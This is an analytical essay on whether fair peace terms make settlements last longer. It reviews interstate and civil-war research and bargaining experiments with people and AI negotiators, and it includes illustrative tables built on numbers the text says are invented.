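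The absence of fighting is a crude sign of acceptance. North and South Korea have kept the ceasefire of 1953 without a peace treaty, across a heavily guarded demilitarised zone, and neither accepts the division of the country as just. Data on disputes between governments also omit the kinds of resistance a weak party is most likely to attempt. They exclude the East German uprising of 1953, as well as strikes, sabotage and deliberate slowdowns at work, because these are not confrontations between two states.

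The most complete victories can be missing from the data, since an annexed state cannot start a new dispute. Germany and Japan dropped out of Peterson and Quackenbush's sample because they lost their independence in 1945, so the study's finding about trade and imposed peace is not based on the best-known example of it.

The underlying records have errors too. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* proposes changes to more than 72 per cent of the dispute data and the removal of 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total. The scholars who maintain the data replied in *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* that the changes barely affected the main findings of two published studies. This is some reassurance about the general quality of work in the field, but it does not confirm any particular result about settlements.

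### Separating fairness from power

A better test would start with the terms of each settlement, such as how much land changed hands, how much money the loser owed and for how long. It would then estimate what terms the balance of power would have produced and measure how far the actual terms differed. If peace lasted longer where winners had taken less than they could, the optimists would have evidence that does not depend on who wrote the treaty.

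Researchers have begun to predict the content of peace agreements in conflicts with insurgents, but not in wars between states. *Forecasting Peace Agreement Content* (2026) examines how well the course of the fighting predicts what an agreement will contain. A similar forecast for wars between states could supply the missing baseline. Even then, most of the differences between the forecast and the actual terms might come from strengths and weaknesses that the forecast missed. The best cases to study would be those in which something unrelated to power changed the terms, such as a close election that replaced a vengeful government with a mild one just before the peace talks.

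The test would also need evidence of what the losers believed, from newspapers, parliamentary debates or surveys, because a strong party cannot gain legitimacy from concessions that nobody notices. It would have to record what the winner spent on garrisons and later confrontations too, because the winners Maoz studied kept their gains partly by starting new disputes. Counting peaceful years alone would not show whether milder terms would have cost them less.

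Studies of peace after war exclude agreements that stopped a dispute from becoming a war, as the Alabama project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, points out. If fair bargains often succeed at that earlier stage, these studies miss those successes. According to the same summary, policymakers should not conclude from such a selected sample that agreements must reflect the balance of power to last.

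To judge whether fairness benefits a party with overwhelming enforcement, it would help to compare close wars with very one-sided ones. If mild terms lengthened peace only after close wars, that would suggest that fairness benefits the winner only while the loser can still do harm. However, the most one-sided wars end the loser's independence more often than other wars do, and when that happens there are no longer two states between which to measure how long peace lasts.

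## Fair terms and lasting peace after civil wars

Records of wars between states rarely show how fair the peace terms were. For civil wars, Daniel Druckman, Cecilia Albin and Lynn Wagner have scored the justice of peace agreements. Agreements that gave the two sides equal rights or equal shares of power lasted longer than others. But researchers who compared agreements with military victories found that peace lasted longer after victories. A strong party may therefore conclude that equal terms are worth offering if it has to bargain, but that it should keep fighting if it could win outright.

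### Scoring an agreement

Druckman and Albin (2011), in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, used sixteen agreements that George Downs and Stephen Stedman, two political scientists, had already studied. The oldest is the 1979 agreement for Zimbabwe, and most of the others date from between 1987 and 1996. Druckman and Albin looked for four principles of distributive justice, which concerns who gets what:

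- Equality: the sides receive the same rights, resources or burdens.
- Proportionality: each side's share depends on a relevant difference, such as the size of its population.
- Compensation: a side receives something to make up for damage or unfair costs.
- Need: people who lack essentials such as food and housing receive them.

Two coders read each agreement separately. They gave a principle 0 if it was absent, 1 if it appeared only in minor provisions, and 2 if the agreement would have been fundamentally different without it. An agreement could score up to 8 across the four principles. The coders' totals had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

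The Dayton Agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, scored 1.67 for equality, 1.33 for proportionality and zero for the other two. Equality scored highly because Bosnia got a three-person presidency with one member from each main ethnic group, and each group got five seats in the upper house of parliament. In the lower house, two thirds of the seats went to the larger of the country's two regions and one third to the smaller, which is closer to proportionality.

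The zero for compensation is harder to understand, because Dayton promised refugees compensation for homes they could not get back. The equality score also covers only the groups that fought. Jews, Roma and other citizens outside the three main groups could not stand for the presidency.

Downs and Stedman had rated each agreement as a failure, a partial success or a success over about two years, based on whether large-scale violence stopped while peacekeepers were present and whether the peacekeepers could then leave without war returning. Druckman and Albin's main results rely on these ratings. They also devised their own rating of durability over five years, but used it only to compare four of the agreements more closely.

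Downs and Stedman had also scored each conflict's difficulty from 0 to 8, with one point for each of eight dangers. The dangers included more than 50,000 soldiers, a hostile neighbouring state, a demand for secession, natural resources that could fund more fighting, and leaders likely to wreck the peace.

### Equal terms and successful agreements

Agreements tended to fail after more difficult conflicts (the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.65). The four principles of justice together had a correlation of 0.56 with success, but equality accounted for nearly all of this. Equality alone had a correlation of 0.76, while proportionality, compensation and need each had correlations between 0.10 and 0.16.

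The averages below come from the scores in *Drivers of Durable Peace* (Wagner and Druckman, 2016), a later study of the same agreements.

| Result | Agreements | Average difficulty (0 to 8) | Average equality (0 to 2) | Average for all four principles (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | El Salvador, Guatemala, Mozambique, Namibia, Nicaragua, Zimbabwe | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Partial success | Bosnia, Cambodia, Lebanon, Liberia | 5.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
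| Failure | Angola (1991 and 1994), Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sri Lanka | 4.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The partial successes followed slightly harder conflicts than the failures did, so the difficulty of the conflicts cannot explain their better outcomes. The partial successes also scored almost twice as high for equality as the failures.

The sixteen agreements show no sign that justice weakens agreements by making the two sides quarrel over which principle is right, as some scholars had expected. But they provide little evidence that every concession the weak party considers just will make a deal more stable. Compensation had almost no relationship with success, and a factory that pays a farmer more for polluted air is offering something closer to compensation than to equality.

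However, sixteen agreements are too few for a firm conclusion. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for equality's correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. For compensation's correlation of 0.10, it runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so compensation could still matter a lot.

### Rwanda and other doubtful cases

The 1993 Arusha Accord, meant to end Rwanda's civil war, scored 4 out of 8, the third-highest total of the sixteen agreements. Within a year, extremists on the government's side began a genocide. Druckman and Albin left Rwanda out of their main calculation because its president had signed under pressure, which in their view made the justice in the text false. They also lowered El Salvador's result to a partial success because the government had not carried out its promised social reforms.

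Both decisions helped their argument. With Rwanda included and El Salvador's original rating restored, the correlation between the four principles and success falls from 0.56 to 0.40, which is not statistically significant. The data also seem to contain an error, since both coders gave Sierra Leone a total of at least 3 but the correlations use 2. Correcting this alone lowers the correlation from 0.56 to 0.50.

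Druckman and Albin could have excluded other agreements for the same reason they excluded Rwanda's. They describe American tactics at Dayton as coercive, and in 1979 Britain got concessions from Zimbabwe's rebels by threatening to recognise the government they were fighting. The result for equality is more robust. The correlation between equality and success is still 0.73 with all sixteen agreements and the original ratings, and 0.68 without the two agreements that scored zero for equality.

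In Rwanda, the most dangerous anger came from people in power who stood to lose it under a more equal deal. Tanzania, the United States and France pressed the government to give the rebels half the command posts in a new army. Hardliners in the government thought they were giving up a lot for very little.

### Hindsight and easier wars

The coders may have known which agreements had failed, since the agreements were well known and most were more than ten years old. That knowledge could have influenced their scores, because deciding whether a principle is central to a text takes judgement. Close agreement between two coders doesn't rule this out, because they can share the same hindsight. In the main calculation, at least, other researchers rated the agreements' success.

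The closer comparison of four agreements lacked this protection. Groups of students at the Australian National University scored both the justice of an agreement and its durability, after reading about the five years that followed. They judged Bosnia's agreement fairer and more durable than Cambodia's, as Druckman and Albin expected, but Guatemala's fairer and less durable than El Salvador's. Druckman and Albin explained this by saying that the justice in Guatemala's agreement mostly addressed past wrongs, not the causes of the war. This is not very convincing because their own coders had given Guatemala the highest possible score for equality.

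Easier wars might also produce fairer agreements. More equal terms did tend to follow easier conflicts (the correlation between difficulty and equality was −0.48). When Druckman and Albin held difficulty constant, equality's correlation with success fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Among the ten hardest conflicts, the five agreements that failed averaged 0.7 for equality, and the five that succeeded at least partly averaged 1.5.

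But eight yes-or-no questions cannot cover everything that makes a war easy to end. The war in Mozambique, for example, was already winding down when the two sides negotiated. Leaders who are tired of fighting may accept equal terms because they have already decided to keep the peace. Equal terms would then be a sign that peace was likely, and adding them to another agreement would do little.

### Fair talks

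Albin and Druckman (2012), in *Equality Matters*, also scored how fairly the negotiators reached these agreements. They counted a process as fair, or procedurally just, if it was open, included the relevant parties, gave each a real chance to influence the result, and let them agree freely. Procedural justice had a correlation of 0.58 with durability, but this fell to 0.24 when they held equality constant. Fair talks therefore seem to help mainly by leading to equal terms.

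Albin and Druckman found that equality explained the link between fair talks and lasting peace whether or not the parties were similarly powerful. The comparison matters because evenly matched armies might split power equally without caring about justice. But the finding does not show how much any strong party gave up.

Agreements were more durable when they promised equal shares of political power or equal treatment, such as the same rights and opportunities for every group. Equal military measures, such as requiring both sides to disarm, did not have the same advantage. They may stop a war without giving either side much reason to value the new order.

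The agreements that ended the civil wars in Zimbabwe and Mozambique both had highly equal terms, but the talks were mediated very differently. British mediators controlled the talks on Zimbabwe so tightly that the two sides never negotiated directly. The four mediators in Mozambique could not threaten anyone and relied on persuasion and personal trust. Both agreements count as successes, so equal terms can last even when an outsider pushed the parties into them.

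Calling Zimbabwe a success is generous, though. From 1983, government troops killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, the stronghold of one of the two rebel movements that had signed the agreement. The rating excludes these killings because it covers only about two years.

Wagner and Druckman tried to measure peace over eight years by scoring reconciliation between former enemies, reform of the army and police, and the quality of government. They dropped a planned fourth measure, economic stability, because it had no clear relationship with the other three. Difficulty had a correlation of −0.72 with this broader kind of peace. Equality had a correlation of 0.45, which was not statistically significant.

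They argue that equality helps indirectly, by getting an agreement through its first two years and so giving the two sides time to rebuild. An adviser could reasonably tell a strong party that equal terms would improve its chances of peace in those two years, but should be less certain about the rest of the decade.

In *Justice Matters* (2019), Druckman and Wagner examined a much larger sample of fifty agreements from 1957 to 2008. They found a statistical path from fair talks to fair terms, then to stable agreements, and finally to durable peace. Justice had a stronger effect on durable peace than various features of the conflict and its setting did. This makes it less likely that the earlier findings came from a few unusual cases or from wars that were easy to settle.

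The path still does not prove that fairness caused the peace. Leaders who trusted each other from the start might negotiate openly, accept fair terms and keep their word, and the data would look much the same.

### Agreements and victories

Roy Licklider's *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars* (1995) examined 91 civil wars since 1945. It tested the political scientist Harrison Wagner's argument that settlements leave both sides able to fight again, whereas victory destroys the loser's organisation. Licklider found that settlements were more likely than victories to break down, but only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious wars.

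Monica Duffy Toft reached a similar conclusion with newer data, arguing in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) that rebel victories in particular were more likely than negotiated settlements to secure peace. *Rethinking Rebellions*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, gives her figures for 137 civil wars from 1940 to 2007. Wars that ended in a settlement were twice as likely to restart as those that ended in victory, and the renewed wars were about 50 per cent deadlier. War returned after 17 per cent of government victories but only 6 per cent of rebel victories.

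Toft thinks settlements fail because they offer benefits for keeping the peace but no believable punishment for breaking it, whereas a victor can punish. She argues that victorious rebels also need approval at home and from foreign governments that dislike seeing rebels overthrow a state, so they tend to allow more political freedom. This supports the optimists because even a winner may share power to gain legitimacy. But new rulers are most likely to need approval while their control is still insecure.

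Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why peace endures*, studied 205 periods of peace after conflicts that ended between 1990 and 2013, including conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. About half of these periods lasted 12 years. Using the same kind of hazard model as the studies of interstate war, they found that the risk of renewed fighting was 2.76 times as high after settlements as after victories, and about four times as high after conflicts that had died down without either.

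The study's category of settlements combines peace agreements with ceasefires, which stop the fighting but leave the dispute unresolved. Ceasefires carried 3.6 times the risk of renewed war that victories did, and peace agreements carried 2.1 times the risk. The second figure is only weakly significant, so victory's advantage over a peace agreement is less certain than the main result suggests. The advantage also disappeared in a smaller sample of about 130 conflicts with data on ethnicity.

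Caplan and Hoeffler also disagree with Toft about which side's victory is followed by a longer peace. They found some evidence that peace lasts longer after government victories than after rebel ones, although their data include only nine rebel victories. An adviser should probably not put much weight on either claim.

### How both findings can be true

Druckman and his colleagues compare agreements with one another, while Licklider, Toft, and Caplan and Hoeffler compare agreements with victories. So fairness can make agreements last longer even if peace lasts longest, on average, after a victory.

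Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of renewed war is 2 per cent after a victory, 3 per cent after an equal agreement and 9 per cent after an unequal one. After ten years, 82 per cent of victories, 74 per cent of equal agreements and 39 per cent of unequal ones would still hold. If half of all agreements were equal, 56 per cent would hold overall. Equal agreements would then last far better than unequal ones, but victories would still last longer than agreements.

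This does not mean that a negotiating government should go back to war. Many governments negotiate because they have tried to win and failed, whereas the victories in the data come from governments that succeeded.

The data also cover only the time after the fighting stops, so they leave out the extra years of war that a victory may require. With the same invented risks over the next 15 years, and assuming that a renewed war would last until the end of that period, an equal agreement signed today would bring about 11.9 years of peace on average, and an unequal one 7.7. A guaranteed victory after five more years of fighting would bring 9.0. The equal agreement is the best choice in this example, even though peace is more secure after a victory.

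If the government could win in one more year, victory would bring 12.1 years of peace and be slightly better than equal terms. The case for equal terms therefore depends heavily on how long and destructive the fight for victory would be. A party with overwhelming enforcement power would be like a government that could win almost at once.

### What victory cost the losers

Licklider found that in wars over identity, mass killing was more likely after military victories than after negotiated settlements. He thought this left outsiders with a dilemma, because the ending that best prevented another war could also be the deadliest for the losers. Measured by years of peace, such an outcome would count as a success if the losers were too weak to fight back.

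According to the *International Security* brief, repression continued after government victories, but governments became less autocratic after rebel victories. Settlements tended to lead to more authoritarian rule over time, perhaps because governments that feared another war tightened their control. Countries where rebels won suffered a sharp fall in economic output at first, but caught up with the others within ten years.

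Sri Lanka's 1987 accord counts as a failure among the sixteen agreements. It promised more self-government for Tamil areas, but the governments of India and Sri Lanka had negotiated it between themselves. The main rebel group, the Tamil Tigers, never signed it and was fighting Indian troops within three months. The coders still gave the accord 3 points for justice, about the average. Terms can look reasonably fair but have little legitimacy among the people who are supposed to disarm.

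The Sri Lankan government destroyed the Tigers in May 2009, and the war has not restarted. A United Nations panel later said that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the last months of fighting. After the war, the government held nearly 300,000 displaced Tamils in camps. This victory brought far more stability than the accord had.

Toft uses Uganda to illustrate the benefits of a rebel victory. Yoweri Museveni's rebels captured the capital in 1986, and he has governed ever since. But other rebels fought his government in the north for about twenty years, and the army moved more than a million northerners into squalid camps. Whether Uganda counts as peaceful depends on whether one treats the northern rebellion as a new war or part of the old one.

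These costs fell mainly on the losers, so a purely selfish victor could ignore many of them.

### Outside enforcement

The political scientist Barbara Walter argues that the commitment problem makes civil wars hard to settle. A rebel group that hands over its weapons has to trust a government that may later be able to break the agreement without much risk. In *Committing to Peace*, Walter reports that only a third of the negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties carried out. Combatants almost always went back to war unless an outside party enforced or verified the terms.

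United Nations peacekeepers may supply some of the missing trust. Caplan and Hoeffler found that settlements without peacekeepers had 2.67 times the risk of renewed war that victories had. When peacekeepers were present, the risk was about 44 per cent lower than after a victory. If that is right, a settlement with peacekeepers can be safer than winning. The result comes from only 20 settlements, though, and the United Nations may have sent troops to places where peace was already more likely. When all types of ending were taken together, peacekeepers made no clear difference.

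The research on justice cannot show that equal terms would have worked without outside help. Downs and Stedman chose their sixteen agreements partly because they expected foreign governments or organisations to play a large role in carrying them out, so the association between equality and success comes from agreements that had such help.

Druckman and Albin found that foreign powers' willingness to commit money and troops correlated only weakly with success (0.25). They concluded that durability depended more on justice than on foreign support. But if nearly every agreement in the sample attracted some foreign involvement, the sample is poorly suited to measuring how much that involvement matters.

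### Which promises help

The broad label "equality" may obscure which terms matter most. Rebels who fought over land might care little about an equal number of cabinet posts. *A substantive approach to peace* (2025), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, shifts the focus from the negotiation process to the issues rebel groups raise. This is useful because the same terms can seem fair to one group and irrelevant to another.

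Caplan and Hoeffler found no evidence that inequality between groups within a country shortened the peace. Lower inequality between individuals may have prolonged it slightly. Many countries lacked data, so neither result is firm. They also describe a study by Martin, who found that sharing power between regions and keeping the armed forces proportional made peace last longer than deals between leaders did. Proportionality mattered more in that study than in the sixteen agreements Druckman and Albin examined.

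D'Amico, Sosa and Melin found in *Private Goods for Peace* that peace agreements were more durable if they gave regions more control over public money or helped former fighters earn a living, for instance through training or direct payments. Most promises of economic development had no effect on durability, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

If legitimacy among the whole population were the main source of stability, promises of development for everyone should also have helped. People may have doubted that the government would keep those promises. But the pattern also fits a strategy of paying only the people most able to restart the war. That costs much less than treating everyone fairly, and a government that could find and disarm every former fighter would no longer need to pay them.

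## Bargaining experiments with people and with AI negotiators

In laboratory bargaining games, people make larger offers when the other player can punish a low one, and many still give something when punishment is impossible. The risk of refusal therefore pushes offers towards fairness, as the optimists' reply assumes. There is much less evidence that a good adviser would steer a strong party towards fairer terms. Experiments with AI negotiators have mostly involved players of roughly equal power who have no further dealings after they agree.

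### Offers with and without the risk of refusal

In an experiment, unlike in a study of wars, researchers can choose which side is strong and can take away one player's power while keeping everything else the same.

The best-known bargaining experiment is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide it that way; otherwise, both get nothing. If the players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would take it.

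Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*. On average, proposers in the ultimatum game offered 40 per cent of the money, and responders refused 16 per cent of offers.

A proposer who offers 40 per cent in the ultimatum game may think it right to share, or may fear a refusal. The dictator game separates these motives because the responder cannot refuse. *Direct Tests*, a paper on models of social preferences, points out that beliefs about what the other player will do can matter in the ultimatum game but are irrelevant in the dictator game. An adviser who could predict the responder's reaction would therefore be valuable to a proposer in the ultimatum game, but not to a selfish dictator.

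*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the ultimatum and dictator games, with and without real money. When players were paid, the two games had significantly different outcomes, so a taste for fairness could not explain the offers by itself. More than half of the paid dictators gave something, but they gave considerably less than ultimatum proposers offered. Doubling the money from $5 to $10 did not change these results.

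Engel's *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011) covers more than a hundred papers. Dictators gave away 28 per cent on average. Just over a third gave nothing, and about one in six gave exactly half.

Taking away the power to refuse thus lowers the average offer from about 40 per cent to 28. Fear of refusal seems to account for the 12-point difference, though this is only a rough estimate because the two averages come from different people, sums and procedures. The 28 per cent figure may also overstate how generous strong parties are. John List found in 2007 that far fewer dictators gave money when the rules also let them take some from the other player, and a strong party outside the laboratory can often take as well as give. A weak party that deals with only one strong party, such as a farmer facing one factory, may also get much less than the average, since more than a third of dictators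 give nothing.

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps the share he or she chose. Bolton and Zwick compared this game with the ultimatum game in *Anonymity versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1995) and found that proposers in the impunity game almost always chose the split that favoured them.

Some responders refuse unfair offers even when refusing costs the proposer nothing, as in the impunity game. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi and colleagues found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders turned down unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game. A similar share refused in a version of the impunity game where the proposer would never find out. These people gave up money out of anger, though, like the weak creatures Hume imagined, they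 could not use their resentment to hurt the other side.

### The most profitable offer

A selfish proposer's best offer depends on how often people refuse each amount. Refusal rates vary between experiments, but in some, responders refused offers of 30 per cent or less at least half the time. The refusal rates in the table are invented to fit that pattern. The other columns show what a proposer dividing 100 points would earn on average. When a refusal fails, the responder has to take the offer.

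| Offer | Responders who refuse | Earnings if refusal always works | If it works half the time | If it works a quarter of the time | If it never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 85% | 13.5 | 51.8 | 70.9 | 90.0 |
| 20 | 70% | 24.0 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 80.0 |
| 30 | 50% | 35.0 | 52.5 | 61.3 | 70.0 |
| 40 | 15% | 51.0 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 2% | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

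If refusal always works, the proposer does best by offering 40. Offering 30 would add 10 points to the proposer's share, but half of the responders would refuse. Even an adviser with no interest in fairness would recommend 40, because the proposer gives up less by conceding those 10 points than they would lose through refusals. This is the general condition for fairness to benefit the proposer. The adviser would recommend against an equal split, which gives up another 10 points to win over very few people.

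On these figures, the proposer's best offer is still 40 when half of all refusals fail, but zero when three quarters fail. The best offer drops to 10 once refusals work less than about 44 per cent of the time, and falls to zero if they work slightly less often than that. A weak party could therefore lose half of its power to resist without getting worse terms, and then lose nearly everything after a small further decline.

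The exact turning point depends on the invented rates, and people might refuse more or less often if they knew that refusal usually failed. Many proposers are not purely selfish, as the dictator game shows. But an adviser that recommends fair terms only because they are profitable could change its recommendation just as suddenly.

What responders know also affects the calculation. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, told some responders the proposers' average offer. Responders then refused more often, and proposers offered more. Telling responders how much money there was to divide had effects of a similar size. An AI delegate could easily give the farmer both kinds of information by finding out what the factory paid the neighbours and what filters cost. The factory would then have a stronger reason to offer more, although the two sides might also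 reach agreement less often.

### GPT-5.4 as the stronger player

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, came closest to testing how an AI treats a weaker party. They had 78 students at the University of Osaka divide 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, which the second player could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer, and if the second player refused that, both got nothing.

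With each new stage, points fall to 60 per cent of their previous value for the first player and to 40 per cent for the second. The first player therefore loses less from delay and is the strong party.

Reasoning backward from the last stage shows what selfish players would do. At that stage the second player should accept almost anything, so the first player would get nearly all of the 100 points. One stage earlier, that prospect is worth 60 points to the first player, so the second player has to offer 60 and can keep 40. At the start, those 40 points are worth only 16 to the second player, so a first player who cared only about money, and expected the same of the other, would offer 16.

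GPT-5.4 made 260 opening offers as the stronger player, of which 253 were exactly 40 and one was 16. It was giving the weaker party far more than the balance of power required, and about as much as human first players gave one another (41.7 on average).

The offer was probably sensible. When the AI's points went to nobody, 86 per cent of people accepted its opening offers below 50, nearly all of which were 40. An offer of 40 therefore earned the AI about 52 points on average, not counting anything it gained after a refusal. By the same measure, an offer of 16 would have earned more only if at least 62 per cent of people had accepted it, and responders in ultimatum games usually refuse offers that low.

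But GPT-5.4 may not have made any such calculation. Offers of around 40 are common among people, and a model trained on human writing could repeat the custom without calculating whether it is beneficial. Fu and colleagues used only one set of delay costs, so the strong player was equally strong in every game. If GPT-5.4 also offered 40 to a player who could not refuse, foresight would not explain the offer. GPT-5.4 was also not advising anyone in these games.

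In one group of games, the AI's earnings could go to another participant, which more closely resembles an AI delegate bargaining for a person or a firm. People in these games accepted 97.6 per cent of the AI's offers below 50. If they did so because they were reluctant to hurt the other participant, strong parties that bargain through AI delegates may meet less resistance to unequal terms, and so have less reason to offer better ones.

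However, the payment rule may have caused some of the difference. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, but did not say outright that the AI's points might go to somebody else. Some people may have accepted poor offers because they thought the AI's earnings would increase their own pay.

When people were the stronger players, they offered the AI an average of 38 points and another person nearly 42. Linking the AI's earnings to a human did not reliably raise their offers. A weak party that sends an AI delegate might therefore get a slightly less generous offer than it would in person.

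The AI sometimes resisted unfair terms itself. As the weaker player, it refused about 18 per cent of offers below 50, and 40 of its 41 refusals left it with fewer points than accepting would have. Its counteroffers gave the other player between 58 and 59 points on average and left the AI with about 42, which were worth 17 after the delay. It would have done better by accepting an offer of 30. A factory's delegate could not safely assume that the farmer's delegate would take any price above the farmer's fallback, although the farmer might not want a delegate that refuses such prices.

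### Advice that people change or ignore

Even good advice helps only if the principal follows it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, whose values were private and differed between players. They took turns proposing swaps, and the other two players decided privately whether to accept. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them to make the trade. Each game lasted nine turns.

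Each group played three games, with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players could always choose not to use the AI.

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured 54 per cent of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate added 8 percentage points, while the Advisor and the Coach made no detectable difference. Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but it is not statistically significant after they correct for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). Players still liked the Advisor best, with 44 per cent making it their first choice compared with 19 per cent for the Delegate. Many who preferred the Advisor said they wanted to stay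 in control.

Players asked the Advisor for help with 55 per cent of their proposals and sent 71 per cent of its suggestions unchanged, so only about two in five proposals came directly from the AI. The Coach had less influence. Only about 30 per cent of players revised an offer after reading its comments, and players kept their first decision to accept or refuse a trade 96 per cent of the time. A warning might have as little effect on an executive who has already settled on a harsh offer.

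In this experiment, people were more cautious than the AI, whereas optimists expect AI to restrain a greedy principal. When people changed the Advisor's proposals, they made trades smaller more often than larger. On their own, they tended towards one-for-one swaps, which look fair but often leave both players with less than they could have had. In the Advisor games, accepted proposals from the AI created about 20 per cent more joint gain than those that people wrote alone.

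Lack of time may explain some of this. Gemini took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, which left players less time to consider its suggestions.

People who used the Delegate showed no sign of exploiting those who did not. In the Delegate games, players who made all their own proposals gained slightly more than players who used the AI. But better bargainers may have been more willing to play alone, and the non-users' advantage over players in the earlier experiment was not statistically significant after correction. Zhu and colleagues did not make any player stronger than the others, so the experiment cannot show how a strong party would use the same help.

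### Greedy, warm and careless agents

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used the same chip game to compare styles of bargaining. They recruited 216 people, then replayed the games with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent starts with guesses about how much the others value their chips, and discards any guess that does not fit what they accept or refuse. Each game included only people or only one kind of AI.

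In games with three colours of chip, people captured 59 per cent of the possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62 per cent. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o tended to offer more than it asked for, sometimes five chips for one. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and other players often refused. They still captured the largest share of the possible gain, 74 to 80 per cent across all versions of the game.

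Greedy offers were profitable because a player whose offer failed could try again on a later turn, and because the other Bayesian agents accepted any trade that earned them money, however greedy the earlier offers had been. An adviser that expected people to behave this way would tell the factory to offer the farmer £21,000, which is £1,000 more than the crops are worth. That would be good advice if the farmer cared only about money, but not if the offer made the farmer angry enough to go to the regulator. An adviser that does not expect people to resent anything would miss this risk however far ahead it planned.

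Qian and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of AI negotiators once they learn that the negotiators concede easily, and that repeated dealings with greedy agents could weaken people's own habits of fairness. An adviser that learned from old ultimatum games might then overestimate how strongly people will resist a harsh offer.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The resulting agents, which could refuse a deal, held 180,098 negotiations over furniture, flats and jobs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (firmness and pursuit of one's own interests).

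Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents and earned more overall, though they earned less per deal. Dominant agents took more from the deals they made but ended more negotiations without one. This gives some support to the idea that hard bargaining can destroy the gains a negotiator is seeking. But when haggling over a price, dominant agents earned more even counting the failed talks.

Warmth is also different from fairness. The warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and left the other side with a better impression, but a factory's delegate could do all of this while paying only £25,000. AI models rated these impressions, though in a separate check their ratings correlated moderately with human ones (0.58).

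Some AI agents make unintended concessions. *The Automated but Risky Game* had nine language models negotiate prices for cars, electronics and homes. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, accepted prices 7 to 14 per cent lower than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid only 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer. Buyer agents with large budgets settled for discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than those with tight budgets got, though all had instructions to get the lowest price they could.

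The agents tended to stop bargaining once the price fell within the budget. The prices alone might therefore look like generosity by the rich, even though the agents' principals had not agreed to share anything.

Newer models also reach deals easily but don't share the gains well. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 bargaining tasks. The agents negotiated over shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. They had to agree on terms such as delivery time or lease length as well as price, which gave them chances to make both sides better off.

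The main score rewards fairness by multiplying the two sides' gains. The quality of a deal is 4 × b × s, where b and s are the buyer's and seller's gains as shares of the largest total gain available. An equal split of the whole gain scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.64, and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. The final score also gives credit for reaching a deal and for reaching it quickly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100.

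Most negotiations ended in agreement within a few rounds, but the deals lost 33 to 43 per cent of the possible joint gain, depending on the model. At most 8.9 per cent of any model's agreements were both fair and nearly free of waste. This standard was not strict, since a split as uneven as 72–28 counts as fair if the two sides waste nothing. In the factory and farmer example, any price from about £42,000 would count as fair.

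Claude Sonnet 4.6 made nearly waste-free deals most often, in 21.2 per cent of cases, but only 8.5 per cent of its deals were fair as well. Skill at finding joint gains therefore did not ensure an equal division. Liu and colleagues also hid extreme clauses in a buyer's message, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers run by GPT-5.4 consistently spotted and refused them. A competent delegate may thus protect a weak party from hidden clauses, even if it cannot secure a good price.

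In some AgenticPay tasks, several buyers compete for one seller's product, which should make the seller stronger. But the score measures the deal on the day the parties agree, so an unfair contract gets the same mark whether or not the buyer would break it a month later.

### An experiment on advice to the strong party

None of these experiments measures what happens when an AI advises a party that knows it is stronger, and none lets the weak party resist a deal after accepting it. Fu and colleagues studied unequal players without advisers, and Zhu and colleagues did not make players unequal when they studied advice. In the ultimatum game, the responder can resist only before there is a deal, whereas the optimists' reply is mostly about strikes, sabotage and revolts against terms already in force.

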